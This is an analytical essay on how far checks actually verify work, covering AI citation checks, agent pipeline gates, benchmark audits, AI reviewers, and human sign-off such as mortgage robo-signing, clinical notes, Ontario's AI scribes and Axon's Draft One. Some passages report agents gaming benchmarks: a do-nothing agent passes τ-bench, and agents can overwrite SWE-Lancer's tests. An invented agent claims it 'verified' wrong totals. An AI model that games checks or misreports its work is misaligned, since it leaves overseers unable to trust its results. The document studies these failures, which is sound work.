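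Published papers are harder to correct than AI answers, partly because invented references can get into the databases that people use for checking. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. Their method accepted a title if several papers cited it, so an invented reference that enough authors had copied would have passed.

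Some evidence suggests that working links and supported claims don't improve together. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated reports by deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long answers with citations. The links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures for every provider. When the agents searched more, factual accuracy fell while the other two measures stayed stable, so someone monitoring only the links would have missed the decline.

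Jeong's results point partly the other way. The three models ranked in the same order on existence and on support, with DeepSeek-V4 best at both and GLM-5.1 worst. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but better use of search could plausibly improve both. A model that finds a paper first and then writes the claim from it has a chance of getting the support right. If it writes the claim first and then looks for a working identifier, an existence check does not reward choosing a paper that supports the claim.

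Existence checks will therefore probably remove many invented references and leave most of the unsupported claims. This isn't established, because none of these studies measured whether the cited sources supported the claims in the same answers before and after an existence check. Researchers could do this by saving each model's answers before and after it used urlhealth and having people read the pages cited in each version.

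## Audits of agent pipelines and of AI checkers

A link checker like the one Rao and colleagues tested also affects when a model ends its work. Once every link works, the checker returns no more errors for the model to fix. Pipelines of one or more agents rely on many such tests. A completion gate is a condition that a step must meet before the pipeline starts the next step or reports that the work is finished.

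### One wrong total, five gates

A wrong result can pass all five of these common checks: the file exists, the program ended without an error, the output fits a schema, the agent reports success, and a second model approves the result.

In an invented example, a firm gives an agent a folder of 240 documents and asks for a spreadsheet of what the firm owed each supplier last year. The caterer sent eleven invoices totaling €9,800 and two credit notes totaling €650, so the firm owed €9,150. The agent writes a short program that treats the credit notes as invoices, which gives €10,450.

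The pipeline checks for the spreadsheet and finds it in the right folder. It then reads the program's exit code, which is zero, meaning that the program ended without reporting an error. The program added €650 in credit notes instead of subtracting it, but that mistake doesn't change the exit code. The resulting figure, €10,450, also passes the schema check, which requires a name and a number in each row.

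The agent then reports that it has processed all 240 documents and verified the totals. This may be true in a weak sense, if it opened every document and checked the totals by adding up the same wrong amounts again. A second model receives the spreadsheet and the agent's report, but not the invoices. It finds a tidy table with no gaps and approves it.

The search for the file is a presence check, and the schema test is a format check. The exit code shows only how the program ran. The agent's report and the second model's approval are harder to classify because their value depends on what each compared. A comparison with the caterer's own yearly statement would have exposed the error.

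### An agent that passed by doing nothing

Benchmarks use similar checks to decide whether an agent has completed a task, and researchers can audit the public ones. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, meaning a pass did not reliably show that the agent had succeeded, and seven had flaws in task validity, meaning an agent could succeed without the ability being tested or fail despite having it.

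The clearest case is τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these, so the benchmark checks whether the booking database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns empty responses also passes this check. Impossible requests made up 38% of the airline tasks, so that agent scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The check always reported correctly whether the database had changed, but it could not distinguish a refusal based on the ticket rules from no work at all.

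One test in CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can attack websites, resembled a pure presence check. It searched the database log for the command SLEEP as evidence that an attack had made the database pause, but the command can appear in the log without the database ever executing it. This flaw raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, agents could overwrite the file that held the tests, insert a test that always passes, and score 100% without completing any task.

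Some of these findings describe what a gate would accept, not what ordinary agents did, but the evidence from KernelBench comes from real output. KernelBench tested programs for graphics chips on random numbers but never varied the data's shape or memory layout. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that an AI system had written, the share that were correct was 31 points lower than the benchmark had indicated. Gates can also reject good work. In one section of OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, 13 of 46 problems no longer worked because websites had changed, and this lowered one agent's score by 28 points. The audit dates from 2025, so developers may have fixed some of these faults.

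The checklist also recommends testing things that the task should have left alone. For document work, this means checking for the requested change and comparing the rest of the file with the original.

### Failures that end without an error

Cemri and colleagues (2025) compiled MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems where several agents work together. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST organises 1,642 traces (records of what the agents did) from seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. A language model labelled the traces. The failures fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in verifying the task.

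*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses MAST to classify failures in its own agents' runs and attributes 23.5% of them to verification. Agents stopped too early in 6.2% of the failures, skipped some or all verification in 8.2%, and verified incorrectly in 9.1%. In more than half of the 17.3% with missing or incorrect verification, a check took place and passed a wrong result, so an instruction to "always verify" would not have helped. These figures are not detection rates, because they leave out the errors that the agents' checks caught.

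In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems with several agents, 75.17% of failures were silent, meaning the system finished and returned a plausible but unusable answer with no error signal. A check that looks only for error signals, such as exit codes, could have caught at most the other quarter.

An error can also become harder to recognise as it moves through a pipeline. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents worked in a fixed order. The later stages produced a confident probability without testing whether the evidence from the earlier stages had any substance. Someone who saw only that probability could not have told that the evidence was thin.

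*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models will not remove all the failures in the taxonomy, because even capable individuals fail in a badly structured organisation. The argument is convincing for the supplier spreadsheet, because the second model could not have found the error without the invoices. A more capable model might have requested them, but that would have helped only if the pipeline could supply them.

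### Documents damaged over twenty edits

Many document tasks involve a long series of edits to the same file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures the damage models do in such tasks with pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first, so nobody has to prepare a correct answer for each edit. In one example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the merged ledger matches the original.

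The DELEGATE-52 benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, recipes and music notation. Each run chains ten pairs of edits. Every edit is a new session in which the model sees the current version of the document and some related files it doesn't need. A program written for each field compares the result with the original. In a recipe, for instance, it would count a change from 200 g of butter to 800 g as serious damage but ignore a change from 200 g to 0.2 kg.

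| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

A score of 100 means that the document came back with its meaning intact. The top three models lost about 25 points on average over 20 edits, and the average loss for all 19 models was about 50 points.

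About 80% of the total damage came from sudden losses of at least 10 points in one pair of edits, which Laban and colleagues call critical failures. This makes early spot checks misleading. With GPT 5.4, 13.9% of runs had a critical failure within the first two edits and 55.2% had one by the end. A user who checked only the first two edits would have seen a critical failure in about a quarter of the runs that eventually had one.

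The kind of damage also depended on the model. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which could be noticed by counting the ledger's entries before and after. With the strongest models, most of the loss came from content that was still there but wrong, which a count would not reveal. Menz's pharmacy scribe showed the same pattern when video removed most of its omissions.

Longer documents and irrelevant files increased the damage. GPT 5.4 ended at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) and at 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Its score in the main test rose from 71.5 to 77.8 without the irrelevant files. Four models scored about 6 points lower on average when given tools to read and write files and run code, although the researchers used only a basic set-up.

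A second model might not notice the damage. The researchers also tried general measures of how similar two versions were, including GPT 5.4's judgement, and none accounted for more than 25% of the variation in the specialised programs' scores.

These results are for demanding editing tasks in which nobody repaired the document along the way. They also depend heavily on the field. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved the content without loss, but the best model reached 98 points in only 11 of the 52 fields. The tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 are 16 months apart, and progress between them was fast, so newer models probably do less damage.

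A firm could use the same method on its own reversible edits, but it would need to confirm that the model had made the edit. A model that changes nothing would pass, like the do-nothing agent on τ-bench, because it returns a perfect copy. Laban and colleagues tested for this shortcut. For a ledger, a simpler safeguard is to require the same number of entries and the same total before and after the split.

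### AI reviewers and planted errors

Planting errors can measure an AI checker's detection rate, as it can a person's. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, during a review of planning policies that aim to improve health. After one researcher had extracted the data by hand, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the extracted table for ten of the sources, the review's protocol, and the sources themselves in two batches of five.

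The model rated the data in the original table as accurate overall and suggested 53 changes. The researchers thought 12 of these might be useful. Most of the others repeated what was already in the table, and four contained text from the wrong place. The researchers then planted 39 errors and ran the review again, and the model found two of them (5%).

The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also accepted the same policy objective for every source, although this was wrong for seven of them. It did not detect a swap of two columns or a swap of rows, which together put the wrong text in 40 cells. The researchers also inserted four random pieces of text, and the model flagged only one as unrelated to its source.

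The model's feedback gave page numbers for many of these false entries, including two of the three random texts it missed. A model can fill in a page number as easily as any other field, so a page number doesn't show that the model checked the page. Where columns were swapped, the page number might even have been right, since the text was still in the source but under the wrong heading in the table.

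The 5% figure probably understates what an AI checker can do now. The model dates from 2024, the researchers deliberately used a simple method, and each prompt covered five documents and many items. Checking one item at a time against one document would be a fairer test of a newer model.

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, got almost the opposite result with a different kind of error. An argument graph records the statements in a text and which of them support or attack others. The researchers made 404 copies from 112 correct graphs and planted one structural defect in each copy. They then asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to review every copy three times and ran a rule-based validator on the same copies.

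| Planted defect | AI reviewer flagged it at least once | Flagged it all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Required field removed | 96% | 93% |
| Same identifier used twice | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a statement that does not exist | 100% | 100% |
| Statements that support each other in a circle | 97% | 97% |

The validator found every defect, as its rules guarantee. It took about a millisecond per graph, while the AI reviewer took nearly three seconds. The AI reviewer did worst on removed fields, which a presence check always finds.

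False alarms were more of a problem. The AI reviewer objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and its verdict on 6.2% of them changed when the same request was repeated. If one graph in 100 had a defect and the reviewer kept these rates, only about one flag in 11 would be right. A pipeline that sent every flagged graph back for revision would then mostly revise correct ones, and some revisions could introduce errors.

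The two studies used different models, so their results do not establish why one checker found 5% of errors and the other nearly all. One likely reason is the kind of error. A circular link is visible in the graph itself, but a checker can detect a wrong date only by comparing it with the source. The graphs were also small, with three to ten nodes. In these studies, AI review looks most reliable on defects that ordinary software can also find.

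Bąba and Chudziak also had the same model fill in extra details for each graph. For three of these details, the schema listed the allowed values, and the model never used any others. A fourth, the argument scheme, names the kind of reasoning, such as an appeal to expert opinion. The schema accepted any text for this detail, although an informal instruction told the model to use a standard list. In 24 of the 112 graphs (21%), at least one scheme was not on that list.

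Neither checker could detect this, because the validator had no list to compare the schemes with and the AI reviewer had no criterion for rejecting them. Adding the list to the schema is an easy fix, but the model could still choose the wrong scheme from the list, much as Nong's extraction program filled in "mixed" for every dataset.

### When agreement between models is evidence

A firm can have two models do the same task separately and send their disagreements to a person, instead of asking one model to review the other's work. Vivekanantha and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which each extracted 384 fields from their eight knee-surgery papers. They counted an answer as fully correct only if it was complete, so an average without its range counted as partly correct.

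| | Gemini fully correct | Gemini partly correct or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT fully correct | 315 | 13 |
| GPT partly correct or wrong | 11 | 45 |

At least one model was fully correct on 339 fields (88.3%). The paper's abstract gives 365 (95.1%), but the counts in its results table add up to 339.

The two models often fell short on the same fields. GPT fell short on 56 fields and Gemini on 58. Both fell short on 45, compared with about 8 (56 × 58 / 384) if their errors had been independent. The models had read the same papers with the same instructions, and many of their errors were omitted details. One paper accounted for 11 of the 28 fields on which both were partly correct.

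Agreement therefore adds only a little confidence. Each model was fully correct on about 85% of fields. The researchers counted 342 fields where the models gave the same answer and it was at least partly correct, which implies that about 27 of these were incomplete. Both models were wrong on another 15 fields, possibly in the same way. When the models agreed, they were thus fully correct 88% to 92% of the time. A person who checked only the disagreements would have found roughly 40% to 60% of the fields with an error.

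Agreement between two values is better evidence when they were obtained in different ways. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a Portuguese scheme that repays people for making their homes more energy-efficient. The scheme received about 80,000 applications, averaging eleven documents each. GPT-4o reads the documents, and the system compares details such as the invoice amount with what the applicant entered. It marks a match "No Verification Needed" and a mismatch "Manual Check".

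This works somewhat like double entry, with the applicant making the first entry and the model the second. The model has to read the document without seeing the applicant's figure, and the researchers' published example prompt does not include the figure.

In a test on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications, 88% of the system's outputs were accurate, and reviewers could skip manual checking on about 76% of fields. Some of those fields contained errors a reviewer would recognise, such as a misplaced digit, so a quick look would still be necessary. The researchers report that missed errors were rare and that reviewers became about 20% more productive.

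The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the system's introduction, which Marques and colleagues take as a sign of fewer mistakes. They may be right, but applicants who received too much have no reason to appeal, so the appeal rate doesn't measure overpayments. A match also cannot expose a false invoice.

The same project includes an example of agreement that proves very little. In a separate scheme for small businesses, GPT-4o summarises long grant applications. For 50 past applications that people had reviewed without AI, the similarity between the model's summaries and the reviewers' averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 is the closest match. For 11 new applications, reviewed with the tool's help, it was 0.99. Marques and colleagues describe this as a substantial gain in alignment. If the reviewers started from the model's summary, though, 0.99 mostly shows that they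 changed very little. The 0.77 is better evidence about the model's summaries, because those reviewers wrote their own independently.

### Checks that stopped nine of twenty proposals

Exact checks can do more than confirm that a field is filled in. In *Agents Propose, Code Verifies, Humans Decide*, Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues (2026) present a system they built to load research tables into a database. Its agents see short profiles of the files and propose how the tables should fit together, but they never write code or handle the full data. Ordinary software then tests each proposal with 39 types of check before a person approves it.

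One dataset, from a study of respiratory viruses, has 151 subjects in seven files, and each file numbers its subjects from 1. The obvious database design identifies people by subject number alone. If the loading software then keeps one row per number, it finishes without an error, but the database has 30 people instead of 151 and most samples are assigned to the wrong person. A check that every sample has a subject would still pass. An agent proposed this design in one of five runs, and the verifier rejected it because the numbers repeated across files.

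The researchers ran the design stage five times on each of four biomedical datasets. Nine of the 20 first proposals failed at least one check, all on two of the datasets. Further rounds of proposals and checks fixed eight, and a reviewer fixed the ninth with a one-line edit. These retries are more useful than retries based only on an answer's format, because the checks measure the data. An agent told that subject numbers repeat, for example, learns something it overlooked in its first proposal.

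The paper reports that the system caught every failure, but it defines a failure as a proposal that broke one of the checks, so a fault outside the 39 types would not be counted. All five runs on each dataset ended with the same way of identifying records, which is some further reassurance, but the runs could have shared a mistake, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini did on the surgery papers.

| The software can test exactly | The software leaves open |
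|---|---|
| Whether an identifier is unique | Whether a descriptive column is in the right table |
| Whether the records that a link points to exist | Whether a blank means "not applicable" or "missing" |
| Whether the design accounts for every column | Which of two conflicting records is right |
| Whether every row was loaded or set aside | Whether the value in the source file is true |

An AI critic reviews some open questions, such as what a blank means, and the software accepts its changes only if they fit the observed values. When two records share an identifier, the loader keeps the first one in the file and sets the other aside with a reason. This records the conflict, but file order determines which value enters the database.

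The system processed 45.1 million values across the four datasets, and the number loaded plus the number set aside equaled the number in the source. In a separate test, it set aside or recorded all nine planted errors, including a row with a missing cell, the word "high" in a column of numbers, and a sample with two different labels. Five of the nine tested weaknesses that the researchers had already found and fixed. None was a believable wrong number, such as 7.3 in place of 1.3. The system would have loaded such a number without flagging it, because it would have matched the source.

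The researchers reviewed the proposals themselves, so the study does not measure how many errors an ordinary reviewer would catch. It also does not compare the system with an agent that loads the data freely. Still, it is good evidence that exact checks can find errors that look reasonable, if someone first works out which properties the data must have. The AI calls cost less than $0.50 per dataset, and most of the effort went into writing the checks.

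### Work graded by hand

Some work has no exact test, so somebody has to read it. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) explains that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch instead judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees' work. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on its scoring guide.

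Not all newer models improved on this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. The tasks come from one small organisation, so the scores may not apply to other offices. But the 17-point gap suggests that reading the work picked up differences that automatic scoring had missed.

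The models often relied on their first attempt, and they chose their own output over better work by people. GLM-5.1 also judged its own citations leniently in Jeong's audit. If a model can approve its own draft, or choose between that draft and a person's, the pipeline could therefore discard the better version and record the step as complete.

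## What a signature or a completed form proves

An organisation that must show that a person reviewed a document usually produces a record, such as a signature, a ticked box or a log entry. The record is good evidence that somebody with that name or login completed the step, but much weaker evidence that they compared the document with anything. Investigators and researchers tested this in two fields before generative AI was widely used.

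### Four hundred documents a day

A US lender that wants to foreclose on a home through the courts can ask the judge to rule without a trial. It supports the request with an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms the details of the loan. In 2010 it emerged that a few employees were signing these affidavits in bulk, a practice now known as robo-signing.

Jeffrey Stephan led the team that handled such documents at GMAC Mortgage. In June 2010 a lawyer for Nicole Bradbury, a borrower in Maine, questioned him under oath. *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (Maine District Court, 2010) describes his team's procedure. Outside lawyers wrote each affidavit and supplied the figures. Stephan's staff printed it, stamped his name on it and brought it to him in a folder. He compared the balance, interest, late charges and escrow with the company's computer system, looked at the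 borrower's name and any due date, and signed. The staff then took the affidavit to a notary, although Stephan had not signed in the notary's presence.

This was a source check of only a few fields. Stephan testified that he did not know whether anything else in the affidavits he signed was true. The affidavit in Bradbury's case stated that a true copy of the loan note was attached, but neither Stephan nor his staff checked whether the attachments were there. The staff did check that the notary had filled in all the required lines.

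Stephan estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day, and that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take 33 hours. An eight-hour day allows 72 seconds per document. Some of the 400 were not affidavits and may have gone faster, but the estimates are hard to reconcile.

Other signers relied on colleagues. ProPublica's *Read the depositions that sparked the foreclosure scandal* quotes a Chase employee who claimed "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Even that claim would have been untrue at GMAC, because Stephan's staff did not verify the information either.

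GMAC called the problem a procedural error and said it believed the affidavits were factually accurate, according to National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and three other regulators published a review of 14 companies that manage mortgages and about 2,800 foreclosure files, which partly supports GMAC's claim. Signers often had not checked what they swore to, but the borrowers in the files were seriously behind on their payments, and the companies generally had the documents to prove their right to foreclose. Some affidavits were wrong about the amount owed, typically by less than $500, and nearly half of these errors were unfavorable to the borrower.

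The regulators also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. Some borrowers had legal protection as members of the military, had just filed for bankruptcy, or had qualified for a trial change to their loan. Stephan could have checked every balance without discovering any of this. The regulators chose the files partly by judgement and warned that they could not use their review to estimate how many such foreclosures there were.

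A signature can therefore falsely indicate that the signer checked the document, even if most of it is right. Bulk signing was a reason to audit the affidavits, but it did not show how many contained errors.

### Examinations that observers did not see

Watching the work gives better evidence than questioning the signer afterwards. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine trainee emergency physicians at two teaching hospitals through 180 patient visits, recorded the conversations and noted each step of the physical examinations. The physicians believed the study was about how they worked, not about the accuracy of their notes.

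The researchers then compared the final notes with the recordings and checklists. Both the trainee and a supervising physician had signed each note.

| | Questions about symptoms | Physical examination |
|---|---|---|
| Body systems in the notes | 1,961 | 1,429 |
| Confirmed by recordings or observers | 755 (38.5%) | 760 (53.2%) |
| Median per visit, in the notes | 14 | 8 |
| Median per visit, confirmed | 5 | 5.5 |

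The figures for examinations include only entries that an observer could verify, such as listening to the lungs. The 38.5% depends on how one reads a stock sentence. More than half of the notes said that all other systems were negative, which the researchers took to mean that the physician had asked about all 14. With that sentence ignored, recordings confirmed 54.2% of the systems listed. A completeness check would accept the stock sentence as a full set of answers.

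Berdahl and colleagues suspect that automatically inserted text is partly to blame. US payment rules had also tied reimbursement to documentation since 1995, which gave physicians a reason to fill in sections that had little to do with the visit. The unsupported entries fit this explanation. Among patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, only 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Physicians usually examined the region relevant to the complaint, but another doctor who later reads that the ears were normal cannot tell from the record whether anyone examined them.

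Nine trainees from one programme are a small sample, and three others withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose. An unconfirmed entry could also be true if the observer missed something, although pairs of observers agreed on 96.8% of what they saw. The researchers also assigned ambiguous symptoms in whichever way favoured the physician. The results are a reason not to use signed human notes as the standard for judging AI notes.

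### Ontario's twenty approved scribes

Ontario approved AI scribes based largely on paperwork. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, selected 20 vendors from which health-care providers could buy. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) reviewed the assessors' comments.

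| Problem in the test notes | Approved vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content, such as "no masses found" or a referral for therapy | 9 |
| A different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Key mental health details missing in at least one test | 17 |
| Mental health details missing in both tests | 6 |

Press reports disagree about how many vendors had missing content because the audit's chart gives 6 and its text gives both 6 and 17. All 20 vendors had at least one kind of error. These are counts of vendors, not error rates. Each vendor submitted only two notes, and one hard-to-hear drug name could account for many of the 12.

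The assessors' findings had little effect on who won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Accuracy had no minimum score, and a bidder with zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls could still have earned 437 points, above the pass mark of 371.

Other parts of the process relied on the vendors' word. Vendors produced the test notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but they could have run each recording several times and sent the best result. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no independent security audit or certificate, though all declared that they had the necessary documents. When vendors submitted one common type of security report, the evaluators mostly checked for its presence. They checked whether it was on time and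 whether it listed any exceptions, but not whether it covered the expected controls for AI risks.

Two Ontario doctors argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on unverified statements was a more important finding than the hallucinations. They have a point, because newer models may fix the errors in the test notes, but a purchasing process that accepts vendors' unverified statements will have the same weakness with the next product.

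Physicians objected that the audit ignored their own review of the notes. In Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026), Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, points out that the tests date from 2024 and that physicians are still responsible for the accuracy of their notes. Will Falk, a consultant, says in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that every serious deployment assumes clinician review.

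The age of the tests is a good reason not to apply the counts to current products. The argument about review is weaker, because it describes what physicians are supposed to do, not how many errors they find. Glauser gives examples of successful review. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, noticed that his scribe had written Iraq instead of Iran and had recorded that a patient who had two drinks a week didn't drink. The second mistake could have affected treatment. But like the ratings in the Davis pilot, these examples cover only errors that physicians noticed.

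### What a mandatory confirmation would add

Under their guidelines, Ontario doctors were supposed to review AI notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended that it do so. Supply Ontario agreed to work with vendors on the "feasibility" of including a mandatory confirmation in future purchases. It also agreed to set minimum scores in future evaluations, but refused to give accuracy more weight.

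Like an approval rate, a log of 1,000 confirmations would look the same whether the doctors had caught 90% of the errors or 20%. The confirmation could still keep unopened notes out of the record, if the button appeared only after the doctor had opened the note. It might also remind a tired doctor to read more carefully, or the doctor might click it out of habit at the end of a visit. Supply Ontario could find out which by introducing the confirmation in some clinics first, then checking a random sample of signed notes against the recordings in clinics with and without it.

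Such a comparison requires recordings, and privacy guidance limits how long clinics keep them. Manitoba tells clinics to set retention to 30 days, and NHS Scotland wants session data deleted automatically unless there is a legal or operational need to keep it. Auditors would have to draw their sample quickly or get permission to keep some recordings longer.

### Instructions to verify

*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) examines 74 official documents, including the Manitoba and Scottish rules. Thirteen of them deal directly with AI scribes. Atiku's "drafting fiction" is the convention that AI text remains a draft until a clinician approves it, and then becomes a professional record. The convention works only if the clinician actually reviews the text.

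The scribe documents all require clinicians to check the notes, and some are fairly specific about what to look for. Australian guidance warns of invented diagnoses, omitted or added treatment steps, and "medication" confused with "mediation". A Welsh health board mentions "does" turning into "does not". NHS England warns about automation bias. An Australian information sheet requires clinicians to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete".

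The documents rarely explain how to review the note. Atiku found that they do not specify whether a clinician should compare it with memory, the transcript, the audio or something else, and few specify how long a careful review should take or how clinics should make time for it. A doctor who skims the note and relies on memory and one who replays the recording could both claim to have followed the instructions, though the second would probably find more errors.

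Ontario's privacy commissioner has a stricter rule that the software should flag unreviewed content and block its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. This makes the review harder to skip but doesn't test how well anyone did it.

Atiku coded the documents alone and left out professional bodies with no regulatory power, such as the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners. Doctors may get more practical instructions from those bodies than the analysis suggests.

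Some court orders name the source to check against. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. But lawyers filed the certificate when they joined a case, usually before they had written any briefs, so it was a promise about future filings and didn't show that anyone had checked them.

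European rules focus more on the conditions for review. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision about a person as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement, so approval given without any thought should not count as such involvement. Neither law sets a minimum detection rate for human reviewers.

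### Placeholders and a flying squirrel

Axon, which makes police body cameras, has tried to make sign-off provide evidence that officers paid attention. Its Draft One software writes the narrative section of a police report from the camera's audio, and an officer then edits and approves it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025) describes four safeguards, two of which are optional for police departments.

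| Safeguard | What the software requires | How an inattentive officer could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders marked [INSERT] | None is left in the text | Delete them or type anything |
| Minimum edits (optional) | Enough of the text has changed | Reword correct sentences |
| Acknowledgement | A name typed under a statement | Type the name |
| Planted "obvious errors" (optional) | None is left in the text | Look only for the odd sentence |

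The software adds a placeholder where the audio lacks a detail, such as the colour of a car. This helps the officer notice the gap. But if the car was silver and the officer types "blue", the software still accepts the report, because it checks only that the placeholder is gone and has no correct answer to compare with the new text.

Officers who sign the default acknowledgement state that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it matches their recollection. They can sign it truthfully without consulting the transcript, which is available next to the draft. They can also copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software prompts them to sign.

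A police department that plants errors in automated reports knows what its officers should find, so it could measure how many of them find it. An American Civil Liberties Union report on automated police reports (ACLU, 2024) gives the example of a planted error in which a flying squirrel enters the scene.

A department can calculate a detection rate from planted errors only if it records each officer's first attempt. Axon's software blocks copying and submission while a planted error remains. This keeps planted errors out of the court file, but it also means that submitted reports don't show which officers missed them at first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, examined Draft One's manuals and public records in 2025. It found that the logs recorded when an officer requested a draft or signed the acknowledgement, and when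 someone changed the settings, but no other Draft One activity. A department with only those logs could not calculate a detection rate even if it planted errors in every report.

A flying squirrel is also far too easy an error to test with, because an officer can spot it by skimming, without checking the report against the recording. EFF gives a more realistic example, in which a suspect says "yeah" to show that they are listening and the report treats it as agreement. A department could test whether officers catch errors like that by planting believable ones in practice reports from closed cases, where no defendant would be affected.

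There seems to be little demand for even the easy test. According to the ACLU, Axon's chief executive said the company was getting "not-great feedback" from police agencies about the planted sentences. A page from the City of Boulder, whose police use Draft One, says safeguards ensure that an officer reviews and approves every report, "ensuring accuracy", but also acknowledges that the drafts can contain mistakes.

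EFF also found that Draft One did not keep the original draft, so nobody could later tell which words came from the AI. An Axon product manager said this was deliberate, to avoid "disclosure headaches" for customers. Axon had also told a Colorado police department about a bug that let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes an analysis in which the company compares drafts with submitted reports. A police department that could do the same would see what its officers changed, but not which errors they missed.

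### Responsibility and deterrence

A signature identifies someone who can answer questions. Bradbury's lawyer could question Stephan because Stephan's name was on the affidavit, and his answers helped expose the practice. Judges have also used signatures to decide which lawyers to sanction over invented cases. This is good evidence that a signature helps assign responsibility once someone has found a problem.

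A signature can also assign responsibility to a person who had little chance of preventing the problem. Atiku warns that when review is rushed or unsupported, the drafting fiction leaves clinicians to answer for errors the software helped create. A second signature may not help, because each signer can assume the other checked, as happened in the lawyers' cases.

The evidence that sign-off deters carelessness is weaker. People may read more carefully when their name is on the document and they could lose their job over a mistake, but there is evidence that signatures often fail to deter carelessness. Berdahl's physicians signed notes that listed far more than the observers could confirm, and lawyers kept signing unchecked briefs after years of publicity about sanctions. Neither example establishes that signatures have no effect, because Berdahl and colleagues had no unsigned notes for comparison,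 and a database of sanctions omits lawyers who check every citation for fear of a fine.

Any deterrent effect probably depends on the chance that somebody will check. Stephan signed thousands of affidavits a month, and few borrowers had a lawyer who would question him about one. A clinic could raise that chance by comparing 50 randomly chosen signed notes with their recordings each month, and it could tell its doctors in advance. After six months it would have checked 300 notes and could estimate how many errors its doctors were leaving in the notes they signed.
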